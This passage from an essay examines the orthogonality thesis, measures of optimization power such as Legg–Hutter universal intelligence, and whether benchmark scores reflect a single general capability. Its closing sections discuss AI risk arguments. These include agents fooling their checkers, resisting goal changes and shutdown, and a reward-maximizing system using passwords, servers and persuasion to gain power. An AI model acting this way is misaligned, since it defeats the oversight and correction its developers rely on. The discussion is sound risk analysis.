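*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly, from biology, that evolved intelligence is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains well how animals came to think as they do, but an AI system can acquire its abilities in other ways. Armstrong quotes a commenter's point that a chess computer would not start feeding the hungry, however good it became at chess.

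### Is optimization power one quantity?

The thesis treats intelligence as a single axis, but a measure of how well systems achieve goals may not rank them in a single order. The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which is expressed in bits, depends on how outcomes are ordered from best to worst. If someone flips a coin 30 times, an ordering that puts the resulting sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimization. To avoid this, Yudkowsky credits a system with a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Specifying one of 2^30 sequences takes 30 bits, so calling that sequence the coin's goal doesn't shorten the description.

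Even among sensible goals, the ranking of two systems can depend on the goal. The table compares the agent at the tray with an agent whose only feature is a Geiger counter reading. It shows the most that each could gain by favouring the right descriptions.

| Goal | Tray agent | Geiger-counter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Isotope A | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Red and isotope A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
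| Red, round, smooth and heavy | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Neither agent's description of a stone determines the other's, so by Blackwell's theorem neither agent can be at least as good as the other for every goal. Ranking them overall requires deciding how much each goal counts. One option is to give equal weight to each of the roughly 1.8 × 10^18 goals that exactly half of the stones meet. If each agent knows how many stones of each description meet the goal, the tray agent succeeds about 91% of the time on average and the Geiger-counter agent about 55%. The tray agent is more powerful in this sense because it has 16 descriptions to choose from instead of two. But the Geiger-counter agent is still the better choice for anyone who cares only about radioactivity.

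The best-known attempt to fix the weights is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They add up an agent's performance over all computable environments, each of which includes its own reward:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × expected total reward in the environment

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment in some universal language, so simple environments count more. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents is more intelligent, although the simple agents they examined kept much the same order under natural choices of language.

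*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of language can matter as much as possible. Any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some language, and AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. The construction uses a language in which a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Following that policy is then nearly always best, even if it would otherwise be foolish.

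The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. It limits how many bits a change of language can add to a program's length, but each added bit halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. The languages in the proof are contrived, and a more natural one might give sensible rankings, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of agreement on which language is natural.

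### What benchmark scores show

In practice, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first combination, a general capability score, accounted for about half. The second accounted for much less and was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks with software but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

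*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models that had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and a standard statistical test found no evidence of a second factor. Yet three factors predicted scores on held-out benchmarks of professional work better than one did, reducing squared error by about 4% of the scores' variance. This improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore summarises these scores well but omits some information useful for prediction.

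*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale, but similarly accepts that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Such a scale is harder to defend when it includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

The correlations also don't show why models improve together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Either way, benchmarks mostly test goals that people have thought to pose and that developers can train for, so they are weak evidence about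 goals far outside a model's ontology.

### The case for a general capacity

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which suggests a better reason to speak of general power. A system's present features determine what it can do now, but a system that can acquire new features, sensors and feedback can learn to achieve goals it was not built for. The agent at the tray does no better than chance at picking isotopes. A more general agent could notice that its picks fail half the time, read about radiation, order a Geiger counter and learn to use it. The same skills would help it acquire many other concepts it lacks.

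Armstrong describes a design that extends an agent's goals in a similar way. One component, the checker, tests whether a goal is being met and punishes the other component when it isn't. The other component is intelligent and wants only to avoid punishment. The combined system pursues whatever goal the checker can test, even if the intelligent component had no interest in it at first. The checker can be very simple, such as a Geiger counter connected to an alarm.

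This capacity can't help if no available instrument or evaluator responds to what the goal is about, and the combined system may settle on fooling the checker. It depends on resources as well as intelligence. The agent that orders a Geiger counter needs to know what to buy and have the money to pay for it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how his measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals, and another replied that wealth is a way of buying other people's intelligence.

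A general capacity to learn new concepts makes a system more powerful at many goals, but not equally powerful at all of them. The system still has to learn each new concept, and how much effort that takes depends on what it already knows. In a contingent world, progress on one skill would do little to make the next easier to learn.

### Which risk arguments need the strong form?

Some arguments about AI risk require only a weak form of the orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out one of them. Training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident that theirs won't. This argument requires only that intelligence doesn't rule out bad goals, not that every goal is equally easy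 to have.

The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show that disaster is *likely*. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers, including Armstrong, for moving from the claim that any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible to wording that suggests all pairings are about equally likely. Even the strong form of the thesis doesn't support that step, because it isn't about which agents developers will build. That depends on their training methods, data and aims.

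Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that people would lose control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at choosing means. They conclude that the two premises can't be combined. But skill at prediction and planning across many fields might be enough to take control, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes that skill. The argument would fail only if this skill also brought better goals, which would contradict the orthogonality thesis.

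The strong form matters most when agents with different goals compete. A forecast that a paperclip maximizer will keep up with every rival depends on its goal barely reducing its efficiency. The hope that an AI with human values could keep up with AIs that lack them depends on the same condition. Christiano therefore thought most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. If only some goals are compatible with high efficiency, complex human values seem more likely to be excluded than paperclips. For example, perhaps only goals about sense data are easy enough to supervise in training.

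Many other dangers require only power over things close to a system's existing concepts. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to keep operating and to prevent changes to their goals. Money and computing power would also be useful to most of them. A system trained on human writing already has concepts of bank accounts, passwords, servers and persuasion. If its goal were to keep its reward signal high, it could use all of these without any concept of what its designers wanted the reward to measure. A gap in its ontology could prevent it from pursuing the intended goal while barely reducing its ability to gain power.
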